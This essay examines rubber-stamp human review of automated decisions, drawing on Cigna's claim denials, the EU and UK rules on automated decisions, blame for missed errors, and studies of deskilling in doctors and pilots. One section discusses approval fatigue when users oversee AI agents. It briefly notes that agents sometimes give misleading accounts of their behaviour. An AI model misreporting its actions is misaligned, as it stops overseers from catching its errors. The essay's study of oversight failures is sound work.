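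According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes the 1.2 seconds, but the number of denials alone suggests that the reviews were brief. A company scorecard credited one doctor with 121,000 denials in two months. If that is right, and she worked eight hours every weekday on nothing else, she had about ten seconds for each.

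Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna says its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before they approved a denial. It adds that they could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the scientific evidence, and that they would reverse a denial on appeal if someone showed that the service was necessary.

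This is a reasonable defence against one kind of error. Checking that the software has matched a code to a list correctly takes little judgement and perhaps little time. But a doctor may also need to recognise a patient for whom the list gives the wrong answer. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a lack of vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". A reviewer could hardly tell that this was wrong from the codes the software had already compared. On Cigna's account, then, the doctors could catch matching errors but probably not cases like his, and if ProPublica's account is right, they were unlikely to catch either.

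Opening the file would not have been enough. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which is hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

Appeals could make the overall review process effective even if the first signature was nominal, but Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If patients with good claims appealed at that rate and always won, 95 of every 100 wrong denials would still stand. Patients with good claims may appeal more often than others, but the bills were typically a few hundred dollars, and former employees said many patients would pay rather than appeal.

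Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (March 2025) dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits and removed three of the six plaintiffs. He allowed the other three to argue that Cigna had breached its duties under the federal law on employee benefit plans, and two of them to sue under California's unfair competition law. According to Courthouse News, he reasoned that treating a denial as properly reviewed merely because "a medical director pushes the button" would conflict with the plain language of the plan. A judge at this stage assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

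Another plaintiff left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dated 12 August, so two remain. Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties asked the court to schedule arguments between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the plaintiffs can represent a wider class of patients. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. When the parties filed this request, the court had not ruled on whether the doctors' review was adequate, and a similar class action was under way in Connecticut.

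### Approving an AI agent's steps one by one

The user of an AI agent often has better reasons to check than an insurance doctor, because the agent is working on her own files. Suppose she asks an agent to tidy a customer database, and she approves thirty harmless requests to open the file, install a tool, sort the records and so on. The agent then asks to delete 212 duplicate records. This request is accurate but incomplete, because twenty steps earlier the agent decided to treat any two customers with the same surname and postcode as one person. If she approves, she will lose the records of married couples and of parents who live with their adult children.

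She has complete power to stop this, since the agent is waiting for her answer, and she would bear the loss herself, but she lacks the relevant information when she needs it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that an approver has to assess each decision as an expert in the task, anticipate unintended results, follow the agent's plan and remember what it has already done. They say current interfaces do little to support this. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users who keep receiving requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also cite research on experienced software developers, who take shortcuts such as assuming an agent will do what its plan says. The agent's explanation may not help either, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their behaviour.

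The reviewer was right to approve the first thirty requests, so a count of her correct decisions would give her 30 out of 31. That score would give a false picture of her oversight, because its effectiveness depends on whether she would have prevented the loss of the records.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes three ways to oversee an agent. Users can audit what it did afterwards, monitor it while it works, or steer it beforehand by setting its task, permissions and working conditions. Approving steps is a form of monitoring. If the user had given the agent a copy of the database, or denied it permission to delete anything, she could have approved all 31 requests without reading them and still had her records. Steering can therefore protect a user who isn't vigilant, but only against harms she thought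 of in advance. An audit might reveal a mistake nobody had foreseen, but she could restore the records only if she had a backup.

### Human review in law

Some laws require human review, while others apply special rules to automated decisions, so an organisation can avoid those rules by adding a reviewer. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is of the second kind. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, for example when the person has given explicit consent, but that person can then usually demand human intervention and contest the result.

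Under European data protection authorities' guidance on Article 22, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, so a bank can't avoid the article just by having an employee sign each loan refusal. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on another way of avoiding the article. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score predicting how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the woman might have had no effective remedy, because the agency could deny making a decision and the lender might be unable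 to explain the score.

In SCHUFA, the court rightly considered how much the automated output influenced the decision, not just whether a person was involved. But strong influence doesn't always make the review nominal. A loan officer who studies every file and agrees with a very good score 99 percent of the time might seem to draw strongly on it, even though she would catch most of its errors. A colleague who never opens a file would have a similar rate of agreement. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites the legal argument that the distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can distort a decision that a person formally controls.

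Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also permits more automated decisions than before, as long as organisations provide safeguards such as a way to obtain human intervention. It keeps tighter limits on decisions involving sensitive personal data. A British lender whose human review is only nominal may therefore be free to automate its decisions, but it must offer its customers those safeguards.

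#### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

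Together the two articles cover information, competence and power reasonably well, but they set no minimum time for a review. A court might regard adequate time as part of the necessary support. Sterz and colleagues find little in the text that directly matches their condition of fitting intentions. They note that the Act's large penalties encourage compliance, but a hospital's fear of a fine doesn't by itself give a tired radiologist a reason to open the next scan.

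Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest protection, because the bias can occur without people realising it, as Kottler said of radiologists. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that Article 14 singles out this bias when exhaustion, lack of motivation and other biases can undermine oversight too.

A larger omission is that neither article specifies how a hospital should maintain its overseers' competence or find out whether it has declined. Article 26 requires overseers who have the necessary competence, so one can argue that a hospital breaks the rule if its radiologists lose that competence. But training records from the year the tool arrived would not show the loss. Spatola reports research in which people who had come to rely on an AI's direct answers became less able to detect even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether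 users can still spot failures after repeated exposure to a system.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. On this reading, a working override button could largely satisfy the article even if nobody had the time or skill to know when to press it. But the article also requires that people can oversee the system effectively, which suggests a stricter reading. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide what "effective" means, because technical standards can create only a presumption of compliance. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* warns that oversight under the Act may remain an illusion of control unless someone makes its conditions explicit.

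Courts will not have to decide soon, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. For the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already subject to the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the duties start on 2 August 2028. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that until late 2027 only contracts will settle whether a human fallback is real, if anything does. That conclusion is too broad for decisions about individuals, because Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to many of them.

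#### US states

American rules differ by state and by industry. Maryland's law on employer health plans requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible when evaluating cases. The state's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply. The plaintiffs suing Cigna argue that a section of California's Health and Safety Code requires licensed physicians, not computers, to decide whether care is medically necessary. An amendment that took effect in January 2025, after the denials in the ProPublica report, explicitly bars AI tools from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. It also requires a licensed professional to consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, which a doctor who saw only a diagnosis code would not be doing.

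Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are developing rules for public agencies that include human review, according to a brief Spatola cites from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. Spatola welcomes the rules but warns that policymakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment".

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions address that confusion more directly. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, must comply by January 2027. The rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Someone who signs denials in batches without analysing them would not qualify. A recruiter might meet all three requirements when her company buys an AI tool, then stop analysing its recommendations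 after a year of good ones. Her company would then have to follow the rules, but it might not notice that she had stopped.

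## Who is wronged and who is to blame when review is nominal

Suppose an agency's algorithm wrongly stops a woman's benefits, and a caseworker approves the decision without opening her file. The agency has obeyed a rule that a person must review every such decision, but the rule hasn't protected her. The rule may even have harmed her, if the legislature let the agency use the algorithm only because of it.

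*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts that prescribe human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. The policies still reassure legislators and the public, so agencies adopt flawed algorithms that they might otherwise have had to fix or abandon, and people suffer the harms that the policies were supposed to prevent.

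### Whether requiring review can be worse than requiring nothing

Green cites much evidence that people oversee algorithms badly. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often err in the other direction, overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. But Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study also caught about half of the better AI's errors, though they introduced more errors than they removed. The evidence therefore shows that human review is unreliable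 and sometimes harmful, but not that people are incapable of it.

Even poor review might be better than none. Suppose that in 10,000 cases an agency's caseworkers would make 500 wrong decisions by themselves, its algorithm would make 1,000, and the algorithm with poor review would make 700. If the agency was going to use the algorithm anyway, requiring review spares 300 people a wrong decision. If the agency adopts the algorithm only because review is required, the requirement leads to 200 more wrong decisions. Even if the requirement made adoption certain, it would increase wrong decisions on average only if the agency had less than a 40 percent chance of adopting the algorithm without it.

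Green's argument therefore depends on how much a review requirement helps flawed algorithms get adopted. His best example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court worried about errors and bias in such tools, and it relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a tool can't improve sentences if it isn't allowed to change them. The court used human review to justify a tool that troubled it, but the case doesn't show how often agencies would give up their algorithms if they couldn't offer a reviewer as reassurance. Some would probably go ahead to save money.

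He adds that some systems, such as police facial recognition, are unjust however accurate they are, and that even perfect reviewers would lend them legitimacy. This is an objection to the systems, not to human review in particular, because any safeguard that made facial recognition work better would lend it legitimacy in the same way.

A defender of the requirement can also say that even an imperfect reviewer gives people someone to appeal to. Green replies that a right to ask for human intervention helps only after the harm has happened, that many people lack the knowledge or means to use it, and that a remedy can take a long time. Cigna's estimate that only 5 percent of patients would appeal fits his reply. Still, a right of appeal that few people use is better than none, provided that whoever hears the appeal looks at the case afresh and doesn't treat the first reviewer's approval as independent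 support for the decision.

Green wants an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that people can oversee it, and then to wait for public review and approval. He doesn't want governments to remove human oversight. His argument is strongest where an agency offers a human reviewer in place of written justification and public review.

The same false assurance can weaken other checks inside an organisation. An emergency doctor who believes that a radiologist has read a scan has little reason to look at it himself. If the report were labelled as drafted by software and unchecked, he might open the images or phone a colleague. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* concludes that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear absence of control.

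### What an organisation owes the person it decides about

Most writing on oversight focuses on the professional who reviews the decision. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that this neglects the person subject to the decision, who needs a chance to understand and question it. That person has at least three claims that nominal review can violate.

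An organisation owes a person the truth about who judged his case. Suppose an insurer writes to a patient that its medical director has reviewed his claim and found the test unnecessary. He will probably assume that a doctor knows something he doesn't, and pay the bill. If the insurer told him instead that software had compared two codes and a doctor had approved the result in a batch, he would know that nobody had considered his symptoms, and he would have a better reason to appeal. By sending the misleading letter, the insurer withholds information he needs to defend himself. It could easily avoid this wrong, because it can write an accurate letter without changing how it reviews claims.

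In serious matters he is also entitled to a hearing, meaning that someone with the power to change the decision considers what he has to say. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) uses "contestability" for a similar requirement, that affected people have real ways to challenge an output and don't just receive an explanation of it. A claimant doesn't get a hearing if the caseworker who reads his letter can't restore his payments, or if the caseworker can restore them but never reads the letter.

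Finally, he can ask for reasons. A reviewer who formed no judgement has no reasons of her own to give. If she first looks at the file after he complains, her justification will only tell him why someone might have refused him, which may have nothing to do with why the agency did. Software can state the reason accurately when a rule excludes everyone above a certain income. The difficulty is with decisions that call for judgement, where the organisation implies that somebody exercised it.

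### When the AI was right

Even if the AI's decision was correct and the most careful doctor would have given the same answer, the patient may still have been exposed to a risk. If the radiologist should have checked his scan and didn't, she took a chance with his health, like a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. Philosophers disagree about whether imposing a risk wrongs someone who comes to no harm, but we can criticise her conduct without settling that. Any claim that she reviewed the scan would also be false, even though the AI's decision was correct.

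Susienka argues for human decisions even when the AI is right. She bases her argument on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people are entitled to simply as human moral agents. A judge who sentences a man to prison shows him this respect by facing what the sentence will do to his life and taking responsibility for imposing it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision, and she thinks an AI can't do it. She adds that an AI's prediction is about people who resemble the defendant in some limited ways, whereas he deserves a judgement about his own case. She also thinks that handing over such decisions degrades the decision-makers, because they stop exercising their own moral capacities.

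Susienka's point about statistics is the weakest part of her argument. A doctor who recommends a drug because it helped most patients of the same age is also reasoning from other people's cases. Susienka can fairly demand that someone take responsibility for applying the general finding to this patient, and a doctor who has considered the patient's circumstances can do that with or without an AI's help. She also concedes that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that a person from a group with a history of biased treatment might prefer an AI judge.

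Much of this may not apply to a head scan. The patient never meets the night radiologist and mainly wants a correct reading. If the hospital told him in advance that validated software would read the scan alone, and the reading was correct, he would probably have no complaint. A man sentenced to life in prison would still have one, even if the court had told him clearly that software chose the sentence. When a decision is correct, honesty about nominal review is therefore sometimes enough to avoid wronging the person, but not when they were owed someone's judgement.

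### The moral crumple zone

When a nominal review lets an error through, the reviewer is on record as having approved it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples to absorb the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, who takes the blame for a failure over which she had limited control.

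One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. French investigators described a combination of causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that they monitored more than they flew. The system's designers and managers had given them little practice at flying by hand.

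Green describes a closer parallel to AI review. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation, and so did the police chief, who said that facial recognition hadn't failed. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but the chief and the companies had given them a tool that, by the chief's own admission, was wrong 96 percent of the time. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns of the same pattern in hospitals, where a nurse may take the blame for failing to catch a chatbot's recommendation of a harmful medicine.

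Sometimes people blame the machine rather than its operator. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. A reviewer who signs an AI's output is more exposed to blame than those technicians were, because her signature makes it look as though she could have stopped the error.

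Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, not about legal liability. She doesn't claim that the pilots did nothing wrong. Her concept is a warning against automatically blaming the nearest person, but it doesn't determine how much blame that person deserves.

### Two radiologists who miss the same bleed

Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding someone responsible for a bad outcome. The control condition, which *Don't blame me* calls causal, requires that the person's actions led or contributed to the outcome. The knowledge condition requires that the person understood the situation well enough to see what was at stake and how to prevent the outcome.

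Suppose two radiologists approve the same draft report, which misses a bleed. A proper check would have taken three minutes. The first radiologist's department allows her thirty seconds a scan. The second has all the time she needs but approves the report without opening the images.

The hurried radiologist gets through 960 scans in eight hours, or one every thirty seconds. If the tool is wrong in 2 percent of drafts, about 19 of them contain an error, and she can properly check no more than a sixth of the scans. She had little control over whether this patient's scan was among those she checked properly, and thirty seconds may not have been enough to see the bleed. If she used that time as well as she could, she bears little or no blame for missing it. Whoever set the pace could have worked out these figures in advance.

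Her colleague could have opened the images and would probably have seen the bleed. She is to blame for missing it, even though she didn't know about this particular error, because she knew that she wasn't looking and that looking was the point of her job. Her manager may share the blame if the records showed her approving reports in two seconds and nobody spoke to her about it.

The hurried radiologist is still partly to blame, though more for her misleading signature than for the missed bleed. She knows the emergency doctor will take her signature to mean she has read the scan properly. Even if she couldn't have caught the error, she could have told the doctor or her manager that she wasn't able to check every report.

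Reviewers' own feelings of responsibility are an unreliable guide to who is to blame. In an experiment in *Don't blame me*, 274 people watched a drone face ten critical situations, each with six possible actions shown on the screen. The software let some participants choose any of the six and limited others to four, two or one. Those with only one option felt less responsible for a crash, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants with one option didn't hold the drone's developer any more responsible than the others did. If hospital staff react similarly, a reviewer without a real choice may stop feeling responsible without anyone else taking responsibility.

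### Whether anyone can demand constant vigilance

The radiologist who clicked through may have a good defence. She has seen months of correct drafts, and Bainbridge argued that even motivated people can't stay alert when almost nothing happens. If nobody can do what the job requires, it seems unfair to blame her for failing to do it.

This defence works for a radiologist who studies each scan but misses a faint bleed in her sixth hour, because no one can reliably stay attentive for that long. It works less well for one who never opens the images, since opening them doesn't take exceptional attention. Many reviewers fall between these cases, having slipped from careful reading into clicking through so gradually that they can't say when it happened.

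A critic can also answer that a professional has choices before her attention fails. She can decline the role, report that the workload makes proper review impossible, or schedule breaks and read the riskiest scans when she is fresh. We hold a surgeon responsible for operating after two nights without sleep, even though tired people can't hold a scalpel steadily, because he could have handed over to a colleague.

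How far this answer goes depends on what she would risk by making those choices. A senior consultant can refuse an impossible workload more easily than a trainee who needs a reference from the person who set it. A radiologist who has reported the problem twice and heard nothing has done much of what anyone can expect. She also can't report a decline in her own checking that she hasn't noticed, whereas her employer can see how long she spends on each scan. Professionals can reasonably be expected to be honest about the limits of their attention and to take available precautions, but not to stay vigilant for eight hours.

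Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a person who sets an AI agent's rules and limits in advance should answer for what it does even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Answering for an outcome in this sense means owing the people affected an account of it, not necessarily deserving blame. If we extend the idea to hospitals, the radiologist owes the patient an explanation of how she came to sign the report. So do the managers who bought the tool and set her workload, and they usually had more opportunity to take precautions.

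### Dividing responsibility

Responsibility for a nominal review should follow what each party could control and find out.

| | What they control | What they can find out | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | How she uses the time she has; whether she speaks up | Whether she is still checking, if she pays attention to it | Skipping checks she could have made; implying that she made them |
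| Employer | Workload, staffing, targets and authority | How long reviews take and how many errors get through | Setting a pace that rules out proper review; ignoring warnings |
| Developer | The tool's accuracy, its interface and its documentation | Where the tool fails and how users respond to it | Avoidable errors; relying on a reviewer who can't catch them |
| Regulator | The conditions for selling and using the tool | Patterns of failure across many organisations | Accepting a reviewer's presence as proof of safety |

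Shares of blame don't have to add up to 100 percent. The Detroit officers' poor investigation doesn't make their chief less responsible for adopting the system, and his decision doesn't excuse everything they did. A developer that knows clinicians have no time to verify every output can't escape responsibility by requiring them to do so in a contract.

Dividing responsibility creates a risk that each party will blame the others. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* draws on the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who distinguish several kinds of responsibility gap. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain why something happened, or nobody in a position to prevent it. Nominal review hides the last of these especially well. The developer expects the radiologist to catch errors, the radiologist expects the tool to make none, and the hospital's paperwork names a person at the point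 where no one is checking. A hospital can reduce this risk by naming in advance both the manager responsible for the pace of review and the radiologist responsible for each report.

### How liability can push experts to agree with the AI

Courts may divide responsibility differently. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, more than 1,300 mock jurors judged a hypothetical case against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In different versions of the case, the AI had found the abnormality, the AI had missed it too, or the radiologist had not used AI. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), participants considered radiologists more culpable if the AI had found what they missed. Lead author Michael Bernstein said this could leave a radiologist in a worse legal position than missing the abnormality without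 AI. Participants were more lenient when the AI had missed the abnormality too, and when they were told how often the AI made mistakes.

These reactions give a radiologist a reason to protect herself by agreeing with the AI even when she doubts it. Suppose it flags 100 scans that she believes are healthy, and she is right about 97 of them. If she overrules every flag, three patients have a missed bleed and a record showing that the software flagged it. If she accepts every flag, 97 patients undergo needless follow-up, but few of them are likely to sue. The threat of a lawsuit may also make her study the flagged areas more closely, which is useful, but it gives her much less reason to search the rest of the scan.

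When the AI finds nothing, a radiologist who agrees with it also gets some protection from blame, because jurors may see two independent opinions that happened to be mistaken. But her agreement doesn't show whether she studied the scan or copied the AI's answer.

A follow-up by the same team, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, suggests that jurors do care about the difference when they can see it. The researchers used the same hypothetical case and varied whether the radiologist reviewed the scan once or twice before reaching the same wrong conclusion. Nearly 75 percent of mock jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after one review, compared with 53 percent after two. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study didn't examine why jurors reacted to AI as they did. Jurors may have taken the second review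 as a sign of diligence. AJMC (2026), a healthcare publication, cautions that the findings may not generalise or predict real verdicts, and that a second review may not help when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

If real jurors react in the same way, the pace her employer sets would increase the hurried radiologist's own risk of losing a lawsuit, because she can't review anything twice in thirty seconds. The jurors' response to error rates offers her some protection. When bleeds are rare, most of an accurate tool's flags can be false alarms, and a juror who knew that would find it less damning that she had overruled one. Her lawyer could tell the jury this only if somebody had measured the tool's error rate.

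## Whether relying on AI wears away professional skill

Whether a radiologist is to blame for missing a bleed depends partly on whether she had the skill to spot it. After several years of using an AI tool, she may have lost that skill. Researchers have looked for this kind of decline in doctors and pilots, and for a related problem in programmers who use AI while learning something new.

### Lost skill, missing skill and lower effort

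Suppose a radiologist found 90 of every 100 bleeds before her hospital bought an AI tool. Two years later the tool breaks down for a week, and she finds only 80. She may have lost some of her skill, which is called deskilling, or she may still have it but not be using it fully, because she has got used to looking where the tool points and only glancing at the rest of the scan. A younger colleague who trained with the tool might also find 80, because he never learned to find 90.

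| | On a test where the expert tries hard without the AI | After the AI has been off for some time | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | Does worse than before the AI arrived | Recovers gradually, through practice | The same expert's earlier scores |
| Failure to acquire skill | Does worse than a fully trained expert | Improves only by learning the skill | Trainees who learned without the AI |
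| Temporary drop in effort | Does as well as before the AI arrived | Recovers as soon as old habits return | The same expert's results on ordinary days |

A single low score is compatible with all three. To tell them apart, the hospital would need to test the radiologist before the tool arrives and several times afterwards, and record how much she practised without it. It would also need a comparison group of similar radiologists who never used the tool, because patients change and departments get busier. None of the studies below did all of this.

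### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any she finds. An AI tool can analyse the video and mark anything that looks like a growth. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial, so from then on the tool switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers could therefore compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

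Nineteen endoscopists performed 795 colonoscopies without AI before the tool arrived and 648 without it afterwards. Each had already done more than 2,000, and they had about 28 years of experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall matters because endoscopists who find adenomas in more of their patients prevent more cancers.

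There was no sign of a fall in detection of the most dangerous growths. Endoscopists found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and they found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. Both kinds of growth are rare, so the study could easily have missed a real change.

#### Other explanations for the fall

The patients in the second period were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Younger people have fewer adenomas, while men have more than women. These two differences don't explain the fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, which was 27 percent before adjusting for age and sex and which the researchers estimate at 31 percent after. Other differences might explain it, since the reason for the examination is unknown for more than a third of the patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and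 clinical reasoning, also mentions seasonal variation and trends over time. The first period fell mostly in autumn and the second mostly in winter.

The endoscopists also seem to have become much busier. Counting procedures with and without AI, the study includes 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second, even after excluding the second period's first 100 at each centre. A doctor with more patients may withdraw the camera faster and miss more. The researchers did not adjust for workload, and the data they list don't include inspection times.

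Lower effort is even harder to rule out, because the endoscopists kept using the AI on other days throughout the second period. When it was off, they may have searched the way they had got used to searching with it on. In a letter the journal later printed about the study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when they had AI assistance. They suspect that endoscopists start looking for the AI's marks instead of for growths.

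Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest in another letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (the same title as the study), that endoscopists may be reallocating their skill. If the AI reliably spots growths, they can focus less on finding them and more on exposing every fold of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. This could be worthwhile while the AI is on, but without it the patient is worse off unless the endoscopist gives spotting growths full attention again. Van de Sande and colleagues accept that reallocation becomes unsafe if hospitals don't preserve the abilities that doctors need without AI.

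In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues say that they designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter. They add that trials would overstate the benefit of AI if the doctors in them had become worse at working without it. A review of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. In the extreme case, where all the doctors in those trials had declined by 6 points, only about 2 points of that gain would be a real improvement on how they used to perform.

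#### The Norwegian follow-up

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced endoscopists found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. The seven less experienced endoscopists did so in 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before.

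Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the fall in Poland may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. A temporary fall would fit a drop in effort well. It would also fit a loss of skill that doctors can quickly reverse, because most of the Norwegian endoscopists had a lot of practice in the last phase, doing dozens or hundreds of colonoscopies.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian endoscopists includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Norwegian study also excluded growths under 5 millimetres. If the Polish endoscopists were mainly missing small adenomas, which would fit their steady results for advanced ones, the Norwegian measure might not have picked up the same change.

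The Norwegian result is even less conclusive about whether AI stops trainees from learning. The less experienced endoscopists did their last phase an average of about 17 months after their first. They might have improved more without AI, but the study had no group of trainees who never used it. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, has the same problem. Detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, and an editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

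The colonoscopy studies give some evidence that experienced doctors get worse at working without AI while they are regularly using it, but not that the loss is permanent. Even a temporary decline harms patients if doctors miss growths when working without AI.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. All had practised flying by hand extensively during training, but only two still sometimes practised with all the automation off.

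The pilots still controlled the aircraft fairly well. Approaching the airport without the autopilot or its on-screen guidance, they left their assigned course once in 48 opportunities and their assigned altitude five times. With the autopilot on, they never left their course and left their altitude once. They had more trouble holding the right speed in the busy minutes after an aborted landing.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, which normally tracks the plane's position and sets each new course, 15 of the 16 made at least one significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Most of these mistakes happened because the pilots lost track of where they were or what came next, though they generally still knew how to operate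 the older navigation equipment.

The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings that would normally alert the crew. All 16 pilots remarked on the faulty altimeter, but five didn't compare it with the others in the cockpit, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off, and for half of the pilots it went off at least four times. Of all the tests, this one is the most like reviewing an AI's output. The pilots could see that something was wrong, but many had trouble working out what it was or acting on it in time.

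During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about flying. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their skills if they follow along while the computer navigates, and lose them if they let their minds wander. This may be right, but a distracted pilot would also make more mistakes on the day of the test without losing any skill. The researchers had no scores from earlier in the pilots' careers, so they could not measure a decline directly.

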